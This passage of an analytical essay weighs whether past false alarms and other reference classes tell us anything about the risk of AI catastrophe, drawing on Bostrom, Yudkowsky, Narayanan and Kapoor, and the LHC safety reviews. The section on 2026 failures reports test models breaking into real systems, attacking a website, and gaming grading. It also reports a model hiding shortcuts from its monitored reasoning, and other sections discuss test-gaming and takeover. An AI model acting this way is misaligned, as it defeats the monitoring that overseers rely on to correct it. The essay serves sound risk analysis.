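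A commenter on the essay compares AI with other ambitious machines, which is a better comparison for the sceptics. Every machine people have built has flaws, and most prototypes break down when run at full power. A rogue AI would have to avoid crashing, gather resources in secret, and defeat people who start out with far more weapons, all without a rehearsal. The commenter concludes that this is possible but looks unlikely given history. This is a fair point against detailed stories of takeover, but it also applies to whatever people build to contain an AI, because that would also be a complicated machine that had to work the first time.

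### Technologies that can kill on a global scale

If nuclear weapons are the only case so far, as Lewis holds, Laplace's rule gives a 33 percent chance of catastrophe for the next one. Adding engineered pathogens and, more doubtfully, the industries that warm the climate makes three cases and lowers the estimate to 20 percent. An estimate that depends so heavily on one or two additions deserves little confidence.

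Worse, none of these cases is over. Nuclear weapons still exist, so it is premature to record them as "no catastrophe". It may be better to count years instead of cases. There has been no global nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945, which gives about a 1.2 percent chance of one in the next year and 11 percent in the next decade. This method treats 1962 and 1995 as equally dangerous, but it at least treats the danger as continuing. The resulting figures are useful for a technology that is only now arriving only if its danger per year resembles that of nuclear weapons.

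*Memetic Judo #1* also reports an argument from Connor Leahy, who extends a trend instead of counting cases. Swords do more damage than clubs, an explosion at an explosives factory can flatten a city block, and a nuclear power's warheads could wipe out many cities. Leahy calls this growing reach the "blast radius" of technology and expects it eventually to cover the whole Earth. The trend holds for the most destructive technologies, but most inventions come nowhere near that limit. The two sides disagree about whether AI will, so placing it among the most destructive technologies assumes the answer.

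### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom writes that "we have just been lucky", rather than protected by wise policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

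Bostrom's main illustration is nuclear fission. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might have banned nuclear physics, but students would have worked out the reason for the ban and somebody would have published it. Governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but only after explosions had destroyed several cities. Nobody could have known that making a bomb would be hard until physicists did the research.

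Bostrom's hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half for over a decade.

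Humanity might well recover from a disaster of that size, so a black ball need not be a one-shot catastrophe. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that we are doomed, because stronger institutions could stabilise the world, and a later invention could remove the vulnerability, as a cheap defence against nuclear explosions would. The possibility of such an invention also breaks one of Laplace's conditions, because some draws would then change how dangerous the others are.

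The urn contains the same inventions as the broad class of new technologies, but Bostrom asks whether somebody will eventually draw a black ball. That chance can be high even when the chance that the next ball is black is low. Under Laplace's rule, after 10,000 harmless draws the chance of at least one black ball in the next 10,000 is about half. Someone who started with even odds that the urn contained no black balls would put that chance at 0.005 percent. We can't tell from the record which starting point is right.

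Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His caution makes most sense if later inventions differ from earlier ones. A long run of stone tools, ploughs and looms is weak evidence about inventions that give a small group the power to kill millions. But the urn analogy doesn't show whether AI is such an invention.

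### A more capable group meets a less capable one

Bostrom notes that inventions have destroyed civilisations other than the inventors' own. European ships and weapons were close to a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals and the Denisovans. People who compare AI to a new species rather than a new tool have cases like these in mind.

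The 75 percent in the table comes from the Neanderthals and the Denisovans. Adding the three regions that Bostrom names makes five cases. If we count devastation, all five qualify and the rule gives 86 percent. If we count only extinction, the rule gives 43 percent, because the indigenous peoples of the three regions have living descendants. But Bostrom chose these cases to illustrate destruction, just as the Pessimists Archive chose its clippings to illustrate foolish alarm. A fair list would also include encounters that ended in trade, alliance or mutual avoidance.

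Another large difference is that people design AI, test early versions and decide how many to make, whereas the Neanderthals had no such control over *Homo sapiens*. If the builders' methods work, these precedents do not apply, but if the methods fail, the comparison becomes more apt, because the people in these cases could not control what the newcomers wanted. The harm did not depend on malice, since newcomers who wanted only land could be as ruinous as those who wanted a war.

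### The dispute over the outside view

Defenders of reference classes often appeal to research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who distinguished the inside view from the outside view. The economist Robin Hanson shared a summary of this distinction in a mailing list post, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005). Someone taking the inside view studies the case at hand, including the intentions of the people involved and the obstacles they face. Someone taking the outside view ignores most of those details and looks up how similar cases turned out.

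For everyday plans, the outside view often works better. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2010) describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had finished those one day before the deadline too. They would have predicted more accurately by using that answer and ignoring their plans.

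Yudkowsky accepts this result but denies that it carries over to AI. With essays, the forecaster has many past cases, and the new one resembles them as closely as they resemble one another. He compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel, and Laplace's rule depends on the same condition. He argues that self-improving AI has no such set of past cases.

Yudkowsky's evidence is that people who take the outside view of AI can't agree on what that view is. A contributor to the forum LessWrong grouped the belief that superhuman AI will arrive with other beliefs that a new world is coming, none of which had come true by that contributor's count. Hanson grouped AI with the great accelerations in growth. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, the population of farmers doubled every 860 years, and the industrial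 economy now doubles about every 15 years. He projected from this that the economy would double every week or two in the next phase. Yudkowsky replied that if he had to choose a class, he would compare AI to the origin of life and to the shift from evolution to human design. He calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side can answer any comparison with another.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection. He described the two views as ends of a continuum, with outside views using surface features whose value is widely known and inside views using more abstract ideas and longer chains of inference. He thought people who argue from "intelligence" and "self-improvement" should say what those abstractions leave out and how well they have worked for other forecasters. This is reasonable, because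 a chain of ten plausible steps can easily go wrong, and someone who has spent years building it may be less likely than others to notice.

Hanson's use of the method also goes beyond listing past panics. In *An Outside View of AI Control*, he imagines a mostly peaceful world in which software does nearly all jobs, and compares the problem of controlling it with similar control problems of the past. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he names evidence that could change his mind, such as single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains. In a later version of his projections, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes in order to dispute it, the world economy enters a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster.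 His outside view therefore does not support the expectation that AI will be just another technology like the railway.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo complains that the term "outside view" has lost its meaning. It originally meant reference class forecasting, which calculates a probability from the frequency of similar events. He found people also using it for extrapolated trends, deference to experts, raw intuition, and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. People who use the term in these other ways rely on the good reputation of a method they have not applied. Kokotajlo roughly guesses that only about 20 percent of uses involve a reference class at all.

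Kokotajlo doesn't object to any of these tools, and says even the suspicion of weird ideas is sometimes appropriate, but he wants people to name the one they are using. He describes analogy as a reference class with lower standards, because the sample can be small and the resemblance weak. By this definition, most comparisons between AI and earlier inventions are analogies, and so is the comparison with a new intelligent species. He also quotes an argument that we must take the outside view of an AI takeoff, a rapid rise in AI capability, because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo calls this exactly backwards, since the outside view would work far better if we had seen many.

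A critical reviewer of the essay replied that the old distinction is useful, that careless use is a poor reason to abandon a term, and that the point of avoiding a word for a while is to think more clearly about the idea behind it. Kokotajlo stood by his advice but called the reviewer's milder version very sensible. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) recommends the smaller change of saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", which would at least remind people that someone using a different reference class could claim an outside view too.

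### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against any class

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), arguing that human extinction by AI has no reference class from which anyone could calculate a useful probability. They add that the usefulness of a reference class is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are a highly reliable guide to future ones. Estimates of car accidents might vary by 20 percent depending on the data used, which is good enough for an insurer. Greece's possible exit from the eurozone was harder to classify, because one could group it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. They consider extinction by AI far more unusual than any of these.

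They mention three classes of past events that people have compared with AI: animal extinctions, global transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. They argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of the risk that an asteroid will end civilisation, even though nobody has seen this happen, just as nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Comparable evidence for AI would be a long series of small losses of control and a theory that linked them to large ones.

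Without data or theory, they write, forecasters can only guess, and their guesses vary enormously. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters tried to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3 percent among the experts and 0.38 percent among the general forecasters. The 75th-percentile estimate among the experts was 12 percent, at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile estimate among the general forecasters.

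A good record on other questions does not show that a forecaster can be trusted on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who calls elections accurately and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this, because skill with elections need not extend to aliens. It also takes a very large number of forecasts to reveal that someone exaggerates rare risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another does too but never reports less than 1 percent. The second will exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring method and about a trillion with another.

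The essay concludes that governments should not restrict AI development based on estimates of AI risk, and should choose policies that help across a range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one. A commenter replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, the essay's claim that restrictions would probably increase it also needs support, and governments should want policies that still help if the risk is high.

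Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also counts against the argument from false alarms. If extinction by AI is too unlike past events for anyone to calculate its probability from them, then past false alarms can't be used to show that the probability is low. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize forecasts of doom because people use them to justify limits on freedom, and they place the burden of proof on whoever wants the limits. That is a principle about government, and it can be sound even if the risk is large.

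The claim that the proposed classes of past cases tell us nothing may be overstated. Those who make it also say that how well a class fits is a matter of degree, so a poor class should give weak evidence rather than none. The history of technology shows that people often adapt to new dangers, but the comparison with AI is too loose to support a figure as exact as 0.01 percent.

### Averaging and causal similarity

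Since no class is clearly right, one might average over several. The simple average of the four estimates in the table is 24 percent. The geometric mean, which gives very small numbers more influence, is about 2 percent. Without the row on other human species, the two averages fall to 7 percent and 0.6 percent. Averaging keeps people from relying only on a favourite class, but the result still depends on which classes they list and which average they use. Kokotajlo also warns against mixing methods with weights set by intuition, because people then wrongly treat the result as the lesson of forecasting research.

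A better principle is to group cases by their causes. Jet engines belong together because the same stresses crack their blades. This principle rules out elevators as evidence about runaway machines and most religious prophecies as evidence about technical warnings. Yudkowsky similarly declines to argue from likeness at all and prefers to reason about causes, even if that yields only weak, vague predictions.

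But the two sides disagree about the causes. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and two human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. Of the guests' 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Opposing guests seldom disagreed about present facts and differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the pattern fits the arguments over which past cases AI should be compared with.

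One pair the researchers compared was LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on the current state of the technology. LeCun says that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history. Yampolskiy says that people can recover from a cybersecurity failure but would get no second chance after an existential one. LeCun's precedents are good evidence if Yampolskiy is wrong about recovery, but nearly irrelevant if he is right. Choosing cases by causal similarity therefore doesn't settle which class to use, but it replaces the question of whether AI is like a train with one that people can investigate, which is whether its failures will be recoverable.

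It also suggests a better way to average, weighting each class by how likely it is that AI works as the cases in that class did. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure that AI is an ordinary technology, with a risk of 0.01 percent, and 10 percent sure that it belongs with technologies able to kill on a global scale, with a risk of very roughly 20 percent. The combined risk is about 2 percent, and almost all of it comes from the chance that AI is not ordinary. Lengthening the list of harmless inventions from 10,000 to 100,000 would lower the total only from 2.009 to 2.001 percent. Evidence about AI that made the reader 99 percent sure it was ordinary would lower the total to about 0.2 percent.

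## Do the methods that exposed false alarms work when failure can happen only once?

People usually found out that a fear about a new technology was false by using the technology. As LeCun tells it, critics of the railway said that passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. The locomotive *Rocket* came close to that speed at a competition in 1829 without harming the men on board. The next year, at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the *Rocket* ran over the politician William Huskisson. The engineer George Stephenson rushed him towards help on another locomotive at about 58 kilometres an hour, but Huskisson died of his injuries that evening. Within about a year, people had learned both that trains did not suffocate passengers and that they could kill someone on the track.

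These early train journeys settled whether speed would suffocate passengers because any harm would have appeared within minutes and affected only the few people on board. The cause would have been obvious, and the driver could have slowed down. Each new journey also repeated the test. If the speed had killed one passenger in 100, there would have been a 95 percent chance of at least one death among the first 300. Later trains carried similar people through the same air, so the result for early passengers held for later ones.

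The harm from leaded petrol was slow and hard to trace, but governments could still ban the fuel once they knew about it. Nobody would have the chance to correct the mistake after a one-shot catastrophe.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people become safer mainly by taking small risks and using what they learn to avoid larger dangers. He contrasted this with "trial without error", a policy of keeping a technology out of use until its developers have solved the problems it creates. He objected that people often discover those problems only through use. If the smallest conceivable harm were enough to stop a trial, nobody could try anything, and people would be stuck with the dangers that the new technology might have removed.

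He also thought that caution could cause deaths. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* summarises his reasoning. Richer people can afford better food, safer neighbourhoods and more visits to the doctor, so a safety rule that makes a country poorer may kill more people than it saves.

Wildavsky called the ability to recover from harm and learn from it "resilience", and the attempt to prevent harm in advance "anticipation". He usually preferred resilience, but accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

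This theory is hard to apply to an AI catastrophe. Wildavsky thought anticipation worked best against dangers that people could predict and knew how to prevent, and nobody can predict with much confidence how an AI system more capable than people would fail. That favours resilience, but nobody can be resilient to a disaster that leaves no survivors. His defence of trial and error therefore applies to AI only if the early errors are small and teach people how to avoid a catastrophic one.

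### The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the early errors will not teach people enough. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that builders will have only one try at controlling a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task.

Their reasoning starts from how developers build AI. Modern systems acquire their abilities by training on huge amounts of data, and nobody fully understands how the resulting systems work. Developers therefore have to judge a system largely by testing it. They can do this safely only while it is too weak to take over, but they need to know how it will act once it is strong enough. A method that controls a weak system may fail on a strong one, which has options that no earlier system had. The developers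 could not then fix the mistake, because a system able to take over could also stop them.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they can't physically repair it after launch. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Experienced engineers made this elementary mistake, but they could build another probe.

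Tests could mislead builders even if the system did not intend to deceive them. An AI that has honestly managed a small budget may never have had the chance to seize a large one, so its record is weak evidence about what it would do with that chance. More worryingly, a system might recognise a test and behave well in order to pass. Builders would then see good results whether or not the system was safe, so a passed test would be almost no evidence of safety.

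This argument shows that tests on weak systems can fail to predict how strong ones behave, but not that they will. Most technologies have a first use at full scale. The engineers of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, learned enough from tests to put it into service, but they missed the metal fatigue that broke up two aircraft in 1954. Investigators then found the cause, and later airliners were safer. AI may also have no single moment when it goes from harmless to unstoppable, because a system's chance of taking over depends partly on how well people defend their computers, laboratories and weapons. If a series of systems, each slightly stronger than the last, tried to escape control and failed, developers could learn from each attempt.

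### Gradual spread and layered defences

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have time for this kind of learning. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they answer the one-try argument by saying that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions long before anyone lets it make momentous ones. For example, a firm would let a system sort invoices before letting it pay them, and would not put a system that paid the wrong people in charge of its investments.

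Self-driving cars have roughly followed this pattern. In October 2023, a Cruise self-driving car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's permits within weeks, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the robotaxi business. The accident was terrible for the pedestrian, but it exposed the problem while Cruise had only a few hundred cars.

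Narayanan and Kapoor also want several layers of defence, so that safety doesn't depend on an AI having the right aims. People can monitor a system, limit what it has access to, and keep the means to shut it down. Suppose three defences each fail to stop one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one in 1,000. But suppose a shared weakness defeats all three one time in 50, perhaps because AI monitors have the same blind spots as the AI they watch. The combined failure rate is then about one in 50, and a fourth defence with the same weakness would hardly lower it.

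In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how slowly the labour market will change, but objects to inferring from gradual effects that AI is like past technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first.

Slow adoption protects people from dangers that grow with the number of users or the importance of the work they hand over. It offers much less protection against a system that becomes dangerous inside the company that builds it, before any customer has bought it.

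### The failures of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) mentions a similar disclosure by OpenAI.

Anthropic's models reached the internet because the company and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected, not because the models had decided to break out. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all the cases occurred in tests that the same partner had built. In one case, a model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

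This is largely how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect things to go. The failures came early, the damage was limited, and Anthropic traced the cause, notified those affected and told the public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the changes the company made. A new automatic monitor looks for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly get online. When it detects this, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched its recent internal tests and found other misconfigured environments that models had made use of, but no outside system was compromised as a result.

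However, slow adoption offered no protection here, because the models did all this before any customer could use them. They also lacked the safeguards against hacking that come with released products. The mistaken description of the environment doesn't fully explain their behaviour either. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, its model Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm.

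Anthropic calls the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept to their exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed evidence or coordinated with other copies. That is reassuring about these models, but it also means Anthropic has mainly shown that it can find misconduct that isn't hidden. People who fear an AI that conceals its aims will want to know whether builders can also find misconduct that is harder to see.

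Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) offers some evidence on this. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. The report describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the written reasoning as well.

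According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

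If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. The number it mentioned fell from about 89 to about 80, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

Training may simply have made certain words rarer, without the model deceiving anyone. Either way, trying to correct the failures made them harder to see. Railway engineers did not have this problem, because slowing a train down does not make its faults harder to see.

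Google's researchers still discovered what had happened. They could compare the reasoning with the solutions, and they were studying a small run that put nobody in danger. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring when testers tempted it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. So far, developers have been able to find and study these failures. That may become harder as AI improves, because people can't easily check the solutions of a system that is better at the task than they are.

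### Testing a collider by calculation

If a trial could itself cause the catastrophe, people have to assess the danger before running it. Physicists did this for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together. Critics feared that a collision could create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. A third concern was that empty space might not be in its most stable state, and that a collision could trigger a change that would spread through the universe.

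CERN, the laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), received one safety report in 2003 and commissioned another before the machine started. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) relied heavily on a natural experiment involving cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth for about 4.5 billion years. Some carry far more energy than the collider can supply. More than 3 × 10²² have struck the Earth with at least the energy needed to match an LHC collision, while each of the LHC's two main detectors would see about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth, and about a billion on the Sun, which has a much larger surface.

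However, the Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions is weaker evidence that the collider is safe than it first seems. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth. The collider's beams meet head-on, so the products may be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. This problem is separate from the question of whether our own survival can be evidence at all.

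Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, tried to close this gap for black holes. Physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once, through a process Stephen Hawking predicted, but nobody had observed this, so they asked what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge, which would slow them to a stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived billions of years of cosmic rays. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to be stable and neutral. This combination is odd because the process that would remove the charge depends on much the same physics as evaporation. Giddings and Mangano assumed it anyway and calculated how fast such a black hole would grow.

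Some theories with extra dimensions predict that gravity is much stronger than usual at very short range and becomes ordinary beyond a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (20 millionths of a millimetre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter within the natural lifetime of the solar system. If it is greater, the black hole could grow faster, but cosmic rays would also have created black holes in white dwarfs, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast neutral black holes. These black holes would have consumed the stars long ago. Astronomers know of white dwarfs at least a billion years old, and Giddings and Mangano used them to rule out any distance above about 15 ångströms. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance. Wherever Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they made the least reassuring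 assumption, such as the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star.

To assess the risk from strangelets, Ellis and colleagues used measurements from an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. These supported the theory that a collision between heavy atomic nuclei behaves like a furnace, in which strangelets would probably melt. Ellis and colleagues compare the chance of making one to that of producing an ice cube in a furnace. Collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot as those at RHIC, and so no more likely to make strangelets. About a thousand of the LHC's own heavy-ion collisions would be enough for a first check of the theory.

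The reviewers concluded that the collisions presented no conceivable danger. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, argues that the evidence did not justify that much confidence. The 2003 report had based its case on evaporation, while Giddings and Mangano's argument depended on eight particular white dwarfs. Ellis and colleagues still cited evaporation alongside the evidence from stars, and it is reasonable to replace a weaker argument with a stronger one. But the experts had declared the collider safe in 2003 without the argument that later did most to answer the critics. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated this kind of analysis for a collider about seven times as powerful while it was still only a proposal.

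The reviews for RHIC, a few years earlier, had been less careful. Kent (2003) recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that one group used the observed rate of exploding stars to put the risk of a strangelet catastrophe below one in 50 million over ten years, then wrote that it was safe to run the machine for 500 million years. But 500 million years is 50 million decades, so their limit was compatible with destroying the Earth within that time. Another group found that under some assumptions they could only put the risk below about one in 10,000, and said that this left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the reassurance after Kent criticised it.

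These figures were upper limits, and the true risk may have been zero. The second group also had theoretical arguments that it considered convincing on their own. Still, with six billion people on Earth, a limit of one in 50 million allows for up to 120 expected deaths. Kent believed that the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original reassurance, and he knew of no attempt to have them reauthorised after the revision.

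In the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski and his colleagues found it unreasonable to expect a chain reaction in nitrogen, but they noted a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way and recommended further work. The physicist Arthur Compton later reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Kent found nothing in the analysis that could have produced such a number. Hans Bethe, who had been central to the work, called the figure "far, far too large" and thought Compton had invented it.

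### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Even a careful calculation may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts put a risk at one in a billion, they are giving the probability of catastrophe on the condition that their argument is sound. The overall probability has to include the possibility that it isn't:

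P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The probability of catastrophe is P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A), where X means that the catastrophe occurs and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose the stated risk, P(X | A), is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is one in 1,000, and the risk of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, or about a thousand times the stated risk. A more precise calculation that lowered the stated risk to one in a trillion would make almost no difference to the total.

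One in 1,000 may be too low an estimate of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical research in which journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. The argument that used exploding stars to assess RHIC had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in how its safety case used our own survival as evidence. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year.

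A calculation with correct arithmetic can still be wrong if it leaves out a physical process. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heated it. In 1954, the designers of the American bomb test Castle Bravo predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers worked at Los Alamos, where scientists had correctly concluded a decade earlier that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

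The risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. An error in a safety report doesn't change the physical danger, and many bad arguments have true conclusions. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has much idea what this risk is for the LHC, and they offer one in 1,000 only as an illustration. The overall risk depends heavily on the value chosen, as the table shows for a stated risk of one in a billion.

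| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |

The formula shows why nobody should take an extremely small risk estimate at face value, though it doesn't prove that the LHC was dangerous. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the probability of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a trillion, the total risk would be 10⁻²⁴, which is ten million billion times larger.

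The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. Someone who doubts that black holes evaporate still has to explain how they would lose their charge, and then why the white dwarfs survive. If three independent arguments each had a one-in-100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But arguments are seldom fully independent, because the same people may have made similar assumptions in each. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that one team look for ways a catastrophe could happen while another assesses the risk impartially. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* also calls for a devil's advocate, arguing that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the whole Earth is at stake.

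### Does AI have anything like cosmic rays?

Cosmic rays were such good evidence because some of them were more energetic than anything the collider would produce, so physicists could reason from violent collisions to milder ones. AI builders have to extrapolate in the other direction, from weak systems to stronger ones, because every system tested so far is weaker than the one people fear.

Large organisations may be the nearest thing to a natural experiment in controlling something more capable than any individual. People have kept most governments and big companies under some control with laws, elections and competition. But organisations consist of people, who need food and sleep, disagree with one another and sometimes report wrongdoing. An AI that could copy itself might have none of these constraints, so the comparison offers only limited reassurance.

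AI also has no equivalent of the furnace model, the theory that let physicists predict that a hotter machine would be no more likely to produce strangelets. Builders can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will be at predicting text. They cannot yet calculate in the same way what it will try to do, or whether good behaviour will become more or less reliable as its abilities grow. Unlike a strangelet, a model can also change its behaviour when researchers penalise the wrong measurement, as the model in Google's experiment did by changing what it wrote.

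Without such a theory, estimates have to come from expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends this by comparing AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. The engineers who warned against launching had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and NASA still had to decide using rough, disputed probabilities. The case also bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that early failures will lead to correction. NASA launched even though seals on the shuttle's boosters had been damaged on several earlier flights, without killing anyone.

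Ord and colleagues' formula applies to informal arguments as well as calculations. LeCun's comparison of the risk from AI to the risk from an asteroid implies, using Tegmark's figure, a risk of about one in 100 million. If there is a one-in-100 chance that LeCun's reasons are mistaken, that estimate holds only if the risk would be below one in a million even then. The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose a reader thinks catastrophe is 99 percent likely if Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is sound and 5 percent likely if it is flawed. If the reader considers the two equally likely, their overall estimate should be 52 percent.

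A sceptic who wants to put the risk from AI as low as the physicists put theirs would need a separate argument that holds even if LeCun is wrong about how engineers will build AI. The physicists had such an argument, because the white dwarfs are evidence of safety even if Hawking was wrong about black holes evaporating.

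## Is our survival so far evidence of safety?

Physicists argued that the Large Hadron Collider was safe by pointing out that the Earth had survived billions of years of cosmic rays. People who dismiss warnings of an AI catastrophe argue similarly that every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong. Both arguments face the objection that if the world had ended, nobody would be here to discuss it.

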